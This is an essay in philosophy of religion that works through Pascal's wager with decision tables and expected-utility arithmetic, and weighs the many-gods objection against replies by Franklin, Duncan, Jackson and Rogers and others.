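# Pascal's Wager and the Question "Which God?"

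## The wager, the objection and the reply

Pascal's wager is an argument that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should bet that he does, because the possible gain is infinite and the stake is finite. It comes from the *Pensées*, the notes that the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left unfinished at his death. Most earlier arguments for religion were attempts to prove that God exists. Pascal's is about what it is sensible to do without knowing whether he does, so *Pascal's Wager* (Jackson 2021) treats it as a pragmatic argument and not an evidential one.

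Many readers respond to the wager by asking which God they should bet on. Religions disagree about whom to worship, and Pascal's reasoning seems to work equally well for several of them. Some defenders answer that this objection misses the point of the argument. Judging between the two sides takes a little decision theory, the study of rational choice. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the wager itself "the first well-understood contribution" to the subject.

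### A bet on a coin

A decision table is a grid with acts as rows and possible states of the world as columns. Each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the person choosing values that outcome. Alan Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. It costs $1 to play and pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails, so the player gains $2 if the coin lands heads and loses $1 if it lands tails.

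| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Play | 2 | −1 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 |

The player can't decide from the table alone, because playing is better in one column and worse in the other. The player also needs credences, which are the probabilities a person assigns to hypotheses. In an example from Skillful Reasoning's *Practical Rationality*, a student who thinks a pop quiz tomorrow is 30% likely has a credence of 0.3 that there will be one. Someone who knows the coin is fair has a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails.

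The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the credence in its column. For playing, it is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2, assuming that the player values each dollar equally and that her choice has no effect on the coin. For not playing, it is 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the basic rule of expected utility theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so she should play. If the prize drops to $2, both acts have an expected utility of 0, and the rule permits either. Ties like this matter a great deal for the wager.

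The same calculation works for credences other than 1/2. Suppose the player suspects that the coin is biased towards tails, and call her credence in heads *q*. With the original $3 prize, playing is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, which is positive whenever *q* is above 1/3. A bigger prize lowers that threshold. If heads leaves her *N* dollars up, she should play whenever *q* is above 1/(*N* + 1), so for a net gain of $999,999 she should stake a dollar on anything likelier than one in a million. Pascal uses an infinite prize, which lowers the threshold to zero, as no finite prize can.

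### The standard wager

Philosophers usually discuss the wager in a modern form with two acts, wagering for God or against him, and two states, God existing or not existing. Wagering for God means believing in him or, for someone who cannot believe at will, taking up a way of life that tends to produce belief.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

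The symbol ∞ stands for the value of salvation. The other three entries can be any finite numbers. f₁ can be read as the value of a religious life if God does not exist, including the Sundays and pleasures given up, and f₃ as the value of an ordinary life without religion. f₂ is what the unbeliever gets if God exists, which Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, takes to be annihilation at death rather than eternal torment.

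Let *p* be the person's credence that God exists. The calculation needs two rules for infinity: adding a finite number to ∞ leaves ∞, and so does multiplying ∞ by any positive number. Then:

EU(wager for God) = (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × f₁) = ∞

EU(wager against God) = (*p* × f₂) + ((1 − *p*) × f₃) = a finite number

For example, suppose a person's credence in God is one in a million. She values a religious life at −1,000 and a secular life at +1,000 if God does not exist, and she thinks an unbeliever gets 0 if God exists. Wagering against God then has an expected utility of 999.999, while wagering for God has an expected utility of ∞. Wagering for God would still have the higher expected utility if the religious life were a thousand times more unpleasant, or God a thousand times less likely. The philosopher Amanda Askell accepts this consequence in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012),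 where she argues that even if wagering felt like continuous torture, the infinite expectation would outweigh it.

Some writers fill in the lower left cell of the table differently. Askell puts 0 there for simplicity, while Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, put −∞, for hell. The choice affects the verdict only when the table includes more than one god, because the same act may then carry both a chance of infinite gain and a chance of infinite loss, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

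Hájek sets the argument out with three premises. The table above correctly describes the choice. Rationality requires a positive credence that God exists. And rationality requires a person to perform the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one. It follows that rationality requires wagering for God. (Whether one *should* do so, all things considered, is a further matter, since there might be moral reasons against it.)

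Each of the premises can be disputed. The second fails for a strict atheist whose credence in God is exactly zero. By the usual convention that ∞ × 0 = 0, her expected utilities are just f₁ for wagering and f₃ for not wagering, and the argument gives no reason to think f₁ is larger. Someone might also decline to assign a probability to a matter on which, as Pascal himself wrote, "reason can decide nothing". Askell doubts that many people can reasonably claim a credence of zero. A credence close to zero does not help them unless they add a principle for ignoring small chances of enormous outcomes, which she thinks is a bad principle. This seems right, though it shows only that the wager is hard to escape by appealing to a zero or near-zero credence.

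The third premise causes problems even in cases that don't involve gods. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The game has infinitely many possible endings, and each adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expectation is infinite. Yet it seems absurd to pay a million dollars for one game. Anyone who agrees has some reason to distrust infinite expectations in general.

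The first premise assumes both that the numbers in the cells are right and that the two columns cover everything relevant to the choice. One can dispute the numbers, for instance by doubting that a finite creature could enjoy an infinite good. The many-gods objection disputes the assumption that the two columns are enough.

### The objection, and what the reply claims

The column headed "God exists" stands for one particular god, presumably the God of the Catholic Church. Other gods are possible, and some might give an infinite reward only to their own worshippers. Anyone with a positive credence in such a god can repeat Pascal's calculation and get an infinite expected utility for worshipping it. So the same reasoning supports incompatible religions and gives no ground for choosing among them.

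An exclusive reward is one that a god gives only to its own worshippers. Jackson's example puts Christianity and Islam in the same table, and both have infinite expected value. In terms of the coin bet, they tie, and the third premise applies only when one act has a higher expected value than all the others.

The reply is that worshipping either god still has a higher expected utility than worshipping neither. If the table contains just these two gods, a person who worships neither has no chance of an infinite reward, so her expected utility is finite. As Duncan points out, such a table gives no reason to prefer Christian to Muslim belief, but it still counts against having no religion. In the thread *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that the wager, read generously, is a case for believing in some type of deity, though Pascal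 intended it for the Christian one. The commenter adds that a person who has considered all the rival hypotheses must still choose among them, and that the choice "almost certainly won't be atheism".

More careful versions drop the talk of deities in general. Jackson and Rogers want to show only that Pascalian reasoning gives people a reason to care about the possible infinite consequences of their actions, and to consider finite consequences once the infinite ones balance. Askell takes the wager as advice to do whatever has the best chance of producing an infinite good. On that reading, a critic who brings up another god adds information about where the infinite goods might be but doesn't fault the advice. She applies this even to a contrary god, a hypothetical one who punishes what other gods reward, for example by sending believers to hell and unbelievers to heaven. She writes that a critic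 who appeals to such a god is already on her side, and that they are merely quibbling over what God wants.

That last point is a larger concession than it appears. If people could not work out what God wants, or if the possibilities cancelled out, they could accept Askell's advice and still have no idea whether to go to church. For the reply to work, there must be some act, or kind of act, that the various possible gods give people an incentive to perform.

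Suppose, to take a case with finite sums, that three lotteries sell tickets at $1 each and a buyer may enter only one. At most one lottery will pay out, and everyone who holds a ticket for it will get $100. The buyer's credence is 1/10 for each lottery paying out and 7/10 for none doing so. A ticket in any of the three has an expected utility of (1/10 × 99) + (9/10 × −1) = 9, while buying nothing has an expected utility of 0. It would be a strange mistake to keep the dollar because the three tickets tie.

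Now suppose an eccentric donor may give $100 to anyone who holds no ticket. If the buyer's credence in the donor is also 1/10, taken from the chance that nobody pays, then keeping the dollar is worth 1/10 × $100 = $10, more than any ticket. If her credence in the donor is only 1/100, keeping the dollar is worth $1, and she should buy a ticket. The donor stands for the contrary god, and his effect on the decision depends on how likely he is.

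Or suppose there is no donor, but a shop sells, for the same dollar, one ticket valid in all three lotteries. Its expected utility is (3/10 × 99) + (7/10 × −1) = 29. The buyer doesn't need to know which lottery will pay. This combined ticket corresponds to a common act, one that earns a reward under all or most of the rival hypotheses. If there were such an act in the religious case, the question "which God?" would be a much weaker objection.

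### What has to be settled

The dispute therefore depends on several matters, and the order matters, because each answer changes what the next one has to cover.

The force of the objection depends on what Pascal wanted the argument to do. If he wanted to bring his readers into the Catholic Church, a tie between Catholicism and Islam is enough to defeat the argument, because it then gives no more reason to choose one than the other. If he wanted to disturb people who live as though nothing infinite could be at stake, the tie does the argument little harm. A defender may also give the wager an aim that Pascal did not have, but should then say so and defend the new conclusion separately.

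The decision table must then include the rival hypotheses, with the rewards and penalties that each attaches to what one does. These rivals can be religious or not. How they affect the choice depends largely on how exclusive their rewards are. A god who saves all decent people, whatever they believe, gives nobody a reason to choose one church over another, while a god who saves only sceptics gives people a reason to stay out of every church.

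Because gods are easy to invent, someone also has to decide which ones count. In the lottery case, the donor mattered at a credence of 1/10 but hardly at all at 1/100. A defender of the wager would like to treat the contrary god like the donor at 1/100, arguing that there is far more testimony for gods who reward belief. A critic can reply that if we can't use reason to decide anything about God, we can hardly use it to decide what he rewards.

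Even if everyone agreed on the credences, the standard wager could not use them to rank the options, because any nonzero chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and gives a 1/10 chance of a $100 prize, while someone without a ticket has a 1/100 chance of getting the prize anyway. Buying is then worth $9 and not buying is worth $1. If the prize is infinite, both are worth ∞. By the same arithmetic, a person who lets a coin decide whether to wager for God does as well as someone who wagers outright. Most people feel sure that a likely infinite reward is better than an unlikely one. The defender needs a rule that ranks the likely reward higher, and a reason to accept that rule other than the wish to save the wager.

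It is still unclear whether the religious case contains anything like the combined ticket. Prayer, honesty, charity and a serious search for the truth are candidates, since many religions commend them. But a god who gives an exclusive reward may ignore them in anyone of the wrong faith, and it is not obvious that any actual religion rewards belief in "some god or other".

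## Step one: what the wager was meant to achieve

Anyone who says that the question "which God?" misreads the wager needs to explain what Pascal was trying to do. The wager appears in a short fragment headed "Infinite—nothing", number 233 in W. F. Trotter's translation of Pascal's *Pensées*. Most of it is a dialogue with an unbeliever who keeps raising new objections. Hacking, whom Hájek quotes, described the manuscript as two pieces of paper with handwriting "going in all directions", so resting a reading on one phrase would be unwise.

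### From the forced choice to the infinite prize

Pascal begins with how little people can know. He writes that we know there is an infinite number but not what its nature is, since it is neither odd nor even. God has neither parts nor limits, so nobody can know by "natural lights", meaning reason without revelation, what he is or even whether he exists. Christians who offer no proof of their religion are therefore consistent. The unbeliever answers that this may excuse the people who preach it but not the people who accept it.

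Pascal then compares the matter to a coin toss at an infinite distance. Either God is or he is not, and we can't tell by reason which way the coin will fall. The unbeliever says that the right course is then not to bet. Pascal replies, "It is not optional. You are embarked." Hájek makes sense of this by taking the bet to be a way of life that a person keeps up until death. Wagering for God only on the last Thursday of each month therefore doesn't count as wagering for him. Someone who never begins has wagered against him, so agnostics don't get a separate row in the table.

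Thirouin (1994), in *Propositions sur le « Pari » de Pascal*, explains the forced choice differently, through a problem Pascal worked on with the mathematician Pierre de Fermat in 1654. Two gamblers break off a game and want to divide the pot fairly. Suppose each has put in $2, the first to win two coin tosses takes everything, and one of them has won the first toss. She would win the game three times in four, so she should leave with $3 of the $4. With that share, she has no reason to prefer stopping to playing on. Pascal called such a settlement a *parti*, and in the wager fragment he writes that an infinite prize "ôte tout parti", which Trotter unhelpfully translates as "It is all divided". Thirouin takes the phrase to mean that no fair settlement exists, because no finite sum would compensate a player for giving up an infinite hope. On this reading, the unbeliever is already in the game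 and is thinking of leaving it with a few years of worldly life as his share.

The first argument for betting on God makes no use of probabilities. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," Pascal writes. Hájek, following the philosopher Edward McClennen, puts it in a table:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Eternal happiness | Life as before |
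| Wager against God | Misery | Life as before |

The worst result of wagering for God is as good as the best result of wagering against him, and if God exists the wagerer does better. Hájek calls this relation superdominance. Anyone who accepts the table doesn't need to consider the odds, unless she is certain that there is no God. But the unbeliever reasonably objects that he may be wagering too much, since a life of religious observance requires sacrifices and he gets nothing in return if God does not exist.

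Pascal answers by comparing the stake with the prize. He supposes that winning and losing are equally likely and the stake is one life. If the prize is two lives, the bet breaks even, because 1/2 × 2 = 1. If the prize is three lives, the bet is worth one and a half lives, and a person who has to play would be imprudent to refuse it. The real prize is an eternity of happy life, so the case for playing is much stronger. The problem is the assumption of equal chances, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". A lottery ticket either wins or doesn't, but that doesn't give it a 50% chance of winning.

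Pascal soon stops relying on it. He argues that an infinite prize justifies any finite stake, however poor the odds, as long as the chances of loss are finite in number. The standard version of the wager comes from this passage. Thirouin points out that Pascal argues on the terms least favourable to himself, granting that God may be very unlikely and that worldly life is worth a great deal, though he believes neither. Pascal also answers the objection that the stake is certain and the winnings are not. He replies that this is true of every bet, and people still bet reasonably.

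Nothing so far depends on a particular church. The premises require an incomprehensible God and an infinitely happy life, and many Protestants or Muslims could accept both. William Chillingworth, a Protestant, had already used similar reasoning in *The Religion of Protestants a Safe Way to Salvation* (1638). In a passage that James Franklin quotes in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory* (2018), Chillingworth asks who would not spend a penny on a small hope of gaining a hundred thousand pounds, then applies the thought to eternal happiness.

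### What the unbeliever is to do

The unbeliever now concedes the argument and asks whether there is no way of seeing the faces of the cards. Pascal answers, "Yes, Scripture and the rest, &c." This bears directly on the many-gods objection, because he would presumably have sent a reader who asked "which God?" to Scripture as well. Pascal has said that reason can decide nothing, yet here he says that there is evidence. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about reason without revelation and the second is about what revelation adds.

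The unbeliever doesn't take up the offer. He says that his hands are tied and that he is made so that he cannot believe, and he asks what Pascal would have him do. Pascal accepts this and tells him to work on his passions instead of looking for more proofs. He should imitate people who were once in his position and began by acting as if they believed, "taking the holy water, having masses said, &c." Pascal says this will make him believe and will "deaden your acuteness", Trotter's mild translation of a French verb that literally means to make someone a beast. When the unbeliever says he fears exactly this, Pascal asks what he has to lose.

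Pascal's last argument is that the convert will gain in this life, even if there is no God. He will be honest, humble, grateful and a sincere friend. He will miss glory and luxury, but Pascal calls these pleasures poisonous and promises others, and says the convert will see in the end that he has given up nothing. If that is right, Hájek observes, the wager stops being a gamble, because the worst outcome of wagering for God is better than the best outcome of wagering against him. The argument would then work even on someone who thought God impossible. But the premise is doubtful, since not everybody finds religious life rewarding, and people of many religions and of none have the virtues on Pascal's list. Thirouin takes this argument to show that the betting model was always temporary, a way of talking that an unbeliever could accept at the start and a believer would discard after finding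 that he had staked nothing of value.

### Believing, practising or searching

"Wager for God" might mean believing in the Catholic God, taking steps that lead to belief, or giving up indifference and starting to search.

Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, takes wagering to mean believing and labels the rows of his tables accordingly. Jackson, in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism*, treats the two terms as equivalent and gives the conclusion as "believe in, or 'wager on', God". Pascal plainly wants the unbeliever to end up believing, but belief is less plausible as the action he recommends. When the unbeliever says that he cannot believe, Pascal's reply begins with the word "True", and a command to believe at once would be useless to someone who cannot do so.

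The advice that follows fits the idea of taking steps much better. The unbeliever asks what he should do, and Pascal answers with things that anyone can do at will. *Une problématique dans le fragment «Infini rien»*, a French study of the body's role in coming to faith, divides the fragment into three parts and treats everything from the faces of the cards onwards as the means of believing. Franklin (1998), in *Two caricatures, I*, also holds that the wager is meant to motivate action and not belief. His reason is that Pascal was a Jansenist, a member of a strict Catholic movement which taught that faith is a gift God gives to whom he chooses. On that view the most a person can do is remove what stands in the way of grace, and Franklin adds that even this is hard to reconcile with the Jansenists' denial of free will.

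Franklin goes further and denies that people who follow the practices gradually deceive themselves into belief. He is probably right that this isn't self-deception, but Pascal does write that the practices "will naturally make you believe". Perhaps Pascal thought that habit could produce ordinary belief and that only God could turn it into saving faith. He doesn't draw that distinction in the fragment, or discuss people who sincerely try to believe and fail. Hájek suggests that a follower of Pascal could say that God would reward the trying, so the reward would depend on effort rather than belief.

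The evidence that Pascal wanted his readers to search comes mostly from outside the fragment. In a remark that Franklin quotes, Pascal imagines an heir who finds the deeds to his house, and asks whether he would decide they are false without examining them. In another note, Pascal applies the reasoning about chances to inquiry, arguing that a person ought to take the trouble to look for the truth because anyone who dies without worshipping the true source of things is lost. His notes on the order of his planned book include a letter urging a friend to seek God, followed by a letter on removing obstacles, which he identifies with a "discourse on the machine". By the machine he meant the side of a person that habit trains. Thirouin reports that Pascal used this title for the wager fragment. If so, the wager was meant to follow the call to search and help someone whose passions kept him from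 responding to it.

Thirouin's account of the game supports this reading with evidence from the fragment itself. He argues that the calculation matters less than the conditions Pascal slips in with it. Pascal repeatedly says that the unbeliever is obliged to play, which makes a man who thought he had postponed the question feel that he has been answering it all along. The calculation itself doesn't convert him, since he accepts it in full and then immediately says that he can't believe.

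Pascal's advice to take holy water and have masses said counts heavily against reading the wager as a call to open inquiry. These practices belong to one Church, and Pascal recommends them as an alternative to looking for more proofs. He also says they will dull the mind, and someone who wanted an impartial investigation is unlikely to recommend that. Moreover, if going to Mass produces belief in Catholicism, then going to the mosque with the same persistence should produce belief in Islam. A convert's new confidence would then be poor evidence that he had chosen the right religion, and he would be less able than before to compare it with the others.

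On balance, the fragment tells the unbeliever to practise Catholicism so that he may come to believe in it. Pascal's larger plan does include searching, but for a God whom he thinks he has already found. So a critic who objects that the wager cannot settle the choice between Catholicism and Islam has understood its aim, but would be wrong to suppose that Pascal expected the wager to settle it alone. Pascal writes in another fragment that he sees many contradictory religions, of which at most one can be true, and that each demands belief on its own authority and threatens those who refuse. Their demands and threats do not persuade him, and he looks instead to fulfilled prophecies, which he thinks only Christianity can offer. Elsewhere he says that if God had allowed only one religion, it would have been too easy to recognise, but that a careful observer can pick out the true one in the confusion.

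Pascal answers "which God?" with historical evidence. Few philosophers now find his evidence from prophecy convincing, and without it he has no reason to send the unbeliever to Mass rather than to another religion's worship. The standard wager omits this evidence, which is one reason the many-gods objection damages it so much.

### Whether his readers had only two options

Pascal's two columns can also be defended as the right ones for his intended readers. Franklin argues that strict Catholicism and atheism are "a fair picture" of the choices facing a worldly Parisian of 1660. Decision theory starts from a real person's credences, so a religion in which that person has no credence doesn't belong in his table. The editors of the first edition of the *Pensées* (1670) similarly added a note explaining that the chapter addresses only a certain kind of person, and claims to show that such people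 should, by their own principles, think it to their advantage to believe.

Saka replies that the educated French knew there were other religions. They had learned of Islam from the Crusades, of Greek and Roman paganism from the Renaissance, of American religions from the voyages of the 1500s, and of Protestantism from several wars in their own country. In a later essay, which Hájek quotes, he adds Judaism and alleged Satanism, and says that Pascal's contemporaries could easily have imagined further religions. He thinks that anyone who says they were right to reject all of these without considering them is endorsing prejudice.

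Saka and Franklin are partly addressing different questions. Saka's examples show what Parisians had heard of, while Franklin's claim is about what they took seriously, and a person can know a great deal about a religion without giving it any credence. But Franklin also holds that credences should be informed, so that a self-serving or careless person cannot settle the matter just by declining to think about it. His argument therefore requires the Parisian's neglect of Islam to be reasonable. Perhaps it was, but living among Catholics doesn't show that.

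Pascal's own notes also count against the two-column picture. He has unbelievers point out that the Turks live and die as Christians do, and have their own ceremonies, prophets and saints. He replies that this is enough to satisfy someone who cares little about the truth, but that anyone who wants it with his whole heart must look into the details. So he expected unbelievers to raise something very like the many-gods objection. Atheism was also not obviously a safer entry in the table than Islam. According to Nautilus' *Why Pascal's Wager Is Eminently Modern*, nobody openly declared himself an atheist until well into the eighteenth century, leaving aside a medieval pamphlet that probably never existed. This is only weak evidence about private opinion, since doubters had good reason to keep quiet.

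Franklin later conceded that Pascal had not stated the options fairly. The option Pascal left out was also Catholic. Jesuits such as Antoine Sirmond and Antonio Escobar y Mendoza thought that good works done with a good intention might be enough for salvation, even for someone who had wagered against God. If a reader gives their view any credence, both rows of the table contain a chance of infinite reward, and the standard calculation ends in a tie even before Islam is considered. Pascal knew the view well, having attacked the Jesuits at length in his *Provincial Letters*. In his notes he calls it ridiculous to think that God offers an eternal reward for morals like Escobar's, but a Parisian who sided with the Jesuits had no reason to agree.

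### What a modern defender can take from Pascal

Even if Franklin were right about Paris, his defence would save the argument only for Pascal's Parisian readers, as he accepts. Franklin writes that the part of the wager that depended on what those readers found credible "does not survive" its setting, but the method does, and it can include whatever options a person now regards as serious. He thinks a modern reader who applies it should seriously investigate the claims of religion, which he rightly describes as a different action from the one Pascal had in mind.

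Franklin compares the modern inquirer to an animal looking for food, which can eat what is in front of it or spend time finding out what lies further off. When the animal knows little about the alternatives, a little more information may greatly change its estimate of them, and is worth having if it is easy to get. People who have looked into only one or two religions are in a similar position. They can put off choosing a faith and decide only which one to examine next and for how long.

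The question "which God?" is much less of a problem for this conclusion, because a person who is unsure which religion is true has all the more reason to find out. But the conclusion needs premises that Pascal did not supply. Pascal sends his unbeliever to Mass because he thinks salvation lies there. A modern inquirer has no such assurance, so the defender must show that inquiring improves her chances of an infinite reward. Inquiry might lead her to the right religion before she dies, or God might reward the search itself. Neither is obvious, and some possible gods may punish her for the delay.

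## Step two: putting the other gods in the table

A modern reader who accepts Pascal's method but not his evidence from prophecy has to redraw the decision table with a column for every rival hypothesis she gives some credence. Critics claim that she can then no longer use the wager to decide what to do. They have argued this using several kinds of rival, some of which weaken the wager far more than others.

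### Imams, churches and real numbers

The eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager by writing, "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Jackson and Rogers point out that a Muslim theologian, al-Ghazālī, did propose a version of the argument before Pascal.

Diderot also doubted that anyone could tell the religions apart in the way Pascal hoped. In *Thoughts on Religion*, he asks why the miracles of Jesus should be true when those of Muhammad, or of the Greek healing god Aesculapius, are false. He adds that childhood education is what keeps a Muslim from baptism and a Christian from circumcision. Someone who compared the testimony for the two religions might still find better evidence for one of them. But someone who hasn't made that comparison can't assume that Pascal's column deserves more credence than the imam's.

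The philosopher J. L. Mackie added to the list in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982). In a passage that Hájek quotes, he says that the one church offering salvation might be that of "the Anabaptists or the Mormons or the Muslim Sunnis", or of people who worship Kali or Odin. Two of these groups regard themselves as Christian, so a person could pick the right god and still join the wrong church. Mackie also suggested that God may have chosen in advance whom to save, in which case nothing a person does will affect her chance of an infinite reward. *Mackie on Pascal's Wager* (Feser 2025) calls these objections important but not fatal. Feser does not admire the wager himself, because he thinks that reason can establish God's existence without it. If he is right, people have evidence that helps them tell some of the columns apart, but they also have much less need to bet.

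The list of possible gods can be made endless. In *Pascal's Wager*, Cargile (1966) imagined, for each real number, a god who likes contemplating that number more than doing anything else. (The real numbers include whole numbers, fractions, and numbers such as π.) To affect the decision, each god would also need a policy on rewards, such as eternal bliss for people who share its favourite number.

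A person who thinks that at most one god exists can't give a positive credence to all of Cargile's gods. At most ten of them can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. By working through these groups, she could list every god with a positive credence in a sequence. But mathematicians have proved that no sequence contains every real number, so nearly all of these gods must have a credence of zero. This does little to help Pascal, since one rival with a positive credence is enough to cause a problem for his argument, and Cargile's example mainly shows how easy it is to make one up.

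### When infinity meets minus infinity

Jackson and Rogers put two exclusive religions and atheism in one table. Each religion's god sends everyone outside that religion to hell. The letter *f* stands for a finite number that may differ from row to row.

| | Christianity is true | Islam is true | Atheism is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | *f* |
| Believe Islam | −∞ | ∞ | *f* |
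| Believe atheism | −∞ | −∞ | *f* |

Let *c*, *m* and *a* be the person's credences in Christianity, Islam and atheism. Then:

EU(believe Christianity) = (*c* × ∞) + (*m* × −∞) + (*a* × *f*) = ∞ − ∞

The row for Islam gives the same sum, ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Suppose it were some finite number *v*. Since ∞ + 5 = ∞, replacing the first ∞ with ∞ + 5 should make no difference, yet it turns *v* into *v* + 5.

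Saying that the sum is ∞ or −∞ would be just as arbitrary. Suppose each day in heaven is worth 1 and each day in hell −1, and someone tries to add up an endless supply of both. If she takes one of each at a time, her running total keeps returning to 0. If she takes two days of heaven for every day of hell, the total grows without limit, even though she eventually counts every day of both kinds. If she takes two days of hell for every day of heaven, it falls without limit.

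So neither religion has an expected utility, and the two no longer tie as they did when the rival gods merely annihilated unbelievers. Having a strong opinion about which religion is true doesn't help. A person who is 90% confident in Christianity and gives Islam one chance in a billion gets the same undefined sum as someone who is evenly divided.

Atheism still comes out badly, because its expected utility is −∞. Strictly, we can't say that −∞ is lower than an undefined sum, but we can compare the rows column by column. If *f* is the same throughout, believing Christianity is never worse than believing atheism, and it is better if Christianity is true. This argument fails if a religious life requires some sacrifice, because atheism is then slightly better in the last column. Even so, atheism's row is hardly reassuring, since it has two chances of hell and none of heaven.

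The atheist could add a god who saves everyone. Duncan considers this in his gentler table, where unsaved people cease to exist at death, and thinks it isn't enough. Suppose someone has 4% credence in a god who saves only Christians, 4% in one who saves only Muslims, and 10% in one who saves everybody. An atheist then has a 10% chance of salvation, while a Christian or a Muslim has 14%. All three expected utilities are infinite, but the defender can plausibly say that atheism is the riskier bet.

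A rival hypothesis that favours atheists does more for them. In *Betting against Pascal's Wager*, Mougin and Sober (1994) suggested that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers call this hypothesis "Atheism+" and put it in the last column of the table.

| | Christianity is true | Islam is true | Atheism+ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
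| Believe Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Believe Islam | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ |
| Believe atheism | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ |

Each row now contains one infinite gain and two infinite losses, so its expected utility is undefined. Comparing the rows column by column doesn't help, because each row is best in one column and tied for worst in the other two. Putting the column for ordinary atheism back in would change nothing, since its entries are finite.

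Atheism+ shows that a rival hypothesis need not involve a god. Hájek gives another example, in which there is no God but people are reincarnated forever and their lives have infinite total value. Critics more often use a contrary god. Duncan traces this reply, through the philosopher Jeff Jordan, to an essay on Pascal by Leslie Stephen (1898), but David Hume had the idea earlier. He wrote in his *Dialogues* that if God took offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics would deserve his indulgence.

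An atheist who uses such a hypothesis needs only to give it a positive credence, not to believe it. As Duncan points out, someone who believed in a contrary god would be a kind of theist. Many philosophers hold that everything except a logical contradiction should get a positive credence. Cargile's gods show that this rule has exceptions, but they give no reason to think Atheism+ is one of them. Pascal's defenders also can't easily object, because they have told the atheist that any positive credence in God, however small, is enough for the wager.

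### Proving too much and proving too little

Critics sometimes object that the wager proves too much or that it proves too little, and the two charges are easy to confuse. Diderot's remark fits the first charge. Pascal and the imam draw tables with the same numbers and reach incompatible conclusions, so at least one of their arguments must have a false premise, even if the critic can't say which.

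The problem seems to lie in the table, because each side has left out the other's god. Putting both religions in the same table corrects both mistakes. But the larger table no longer singles out one faith, so the argument is open to the charge of proving too little. A defender who answers Diderot by adding columns therefore gives up the conclusion Pascal wanted.

How much the wager still proves depends on which rivals are in the table. If every rival is a god who saves his own worshippers and annihilates everyone else, the wager leaves open which religion to join but still counts against joining none. If the table also includes Atheism+ or a contrary god, the wager leaves open whether to be religious at all. The first result doesn't establish the second, so a critic can't refute the wager just by listing many churches, as Mackie tried to do.

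### Duncan's ambitious and modest objections

In the version of the objection that Duncan calls ambitious, a contrary god defeats the wager at any credence above zero. His contrary god saves people who have no religion and annihilates believers. With this god in the table, Christianity, Islam and having no religion all have infinite expected utility, so by the wager's own reasoning the unbeliever seems as rational as anyone else.

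Duncan thinks this proves far too much about choices in general. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, all black except one white one, and two tickets for an infinite prize. One ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and the other wins only if the white one is. Both have infinite expected utility, but the first is plainly better. Any rule that ranks the first ticket higher will also apply to gods, so the unbeliever will have to show that a contrary god is likely enough, which the ambitious objection doesn't do.

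There are several candidates for the rule. Duncan himself proposes replacing ∞ with *H*, a finite number large enough to far outweigh every worldly good.

| | Christian god | Muslim god | Contrary god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | *H* | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | *H* | finite | finite |
| No religion | finite | finite | *H* | finite |

Let *c* now be the credence in the Christian god of this table and *s* the credence in the contrary god. Let *D* be the worldly advantage of having no religion, after weighting all the finite entries by their credences. Then:

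EU(Christianity) − EU(no religion) = *H*(*c* − *s*) − *D*

Christianity has the higher expected utility if *c* − *s* is greater than *D*/*H*. Since *H* is enormous, *D*/*H* is practically zero, so the result depends in practice on whether *c* is greater than *s*. Duncan mentions credences of 0.00002 and 0.00001. If these are *c* and *s*, *H* is a trillion and *D* is 2,000, Christianity comes out ahead by almost ten million units, even though the person thinks both gods very unlikely.

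Graham Oppy, in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, writes that atheists and agnostics typically see no more reason, "or at any rate, hardly any more", to believe in the Christian God than in countless alternatives. The difference between "no more" and "hardly any more" is decisive by Duncan's arithmetic, because an unbeliever who grants the Christian god even the slightest advantage over the contrary one loses the argument.

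Duncan's modest objection is that nobody is in a position to judge that *c* is greater than *s*. He first argues that both numbers are tiny, because a perfect being would not refuse people salvation for morally innocent beliefs. Philip Quinn had answered a similar complaint by saying that salvation is a gift no one deserves, so no one can call it unjust to be left out. Duncan responds with the example of a teacher who gives undeserved Halloween sweets to every child in the class except one, whose red hair she dislikes. She owed the children nothing, but she still treated that child unfairly. If the argument is sound, a perfect god with exclusive rewards may be impossible. But people can't be certain that it is sound, so Duncan gives such gods a credence of a small fraction of 1%.

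Duncan then looks for differences within that narrow range. The New Testament offers some evidence for a god who favours Christians, though he thinks it very weak, and no scripture supports the contrary god. But the wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God, so the unbeliever is following the evidence and the believer is going beyond it. A god who favoured unbelievers would at least be rewarding an intellectual virtue. Duncan finds such a god less appalling than one who withholds the evidence and then saves only people who believe anyway. He concludes that nobody can weigh the scriptural point against the moral one precisely enough to say which god is more likely.

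This objection is much better than the ambitious one, but its moral argument applies only to perfect gods. An imperfect god might favour Christians for no good reason. Duncan replies that Christian scripture can't be evidence for such a god, because Christians don't worship a flawed one. But a reader could treat scripture as some evidence of how God behaves while doubting what it says about his goodness.

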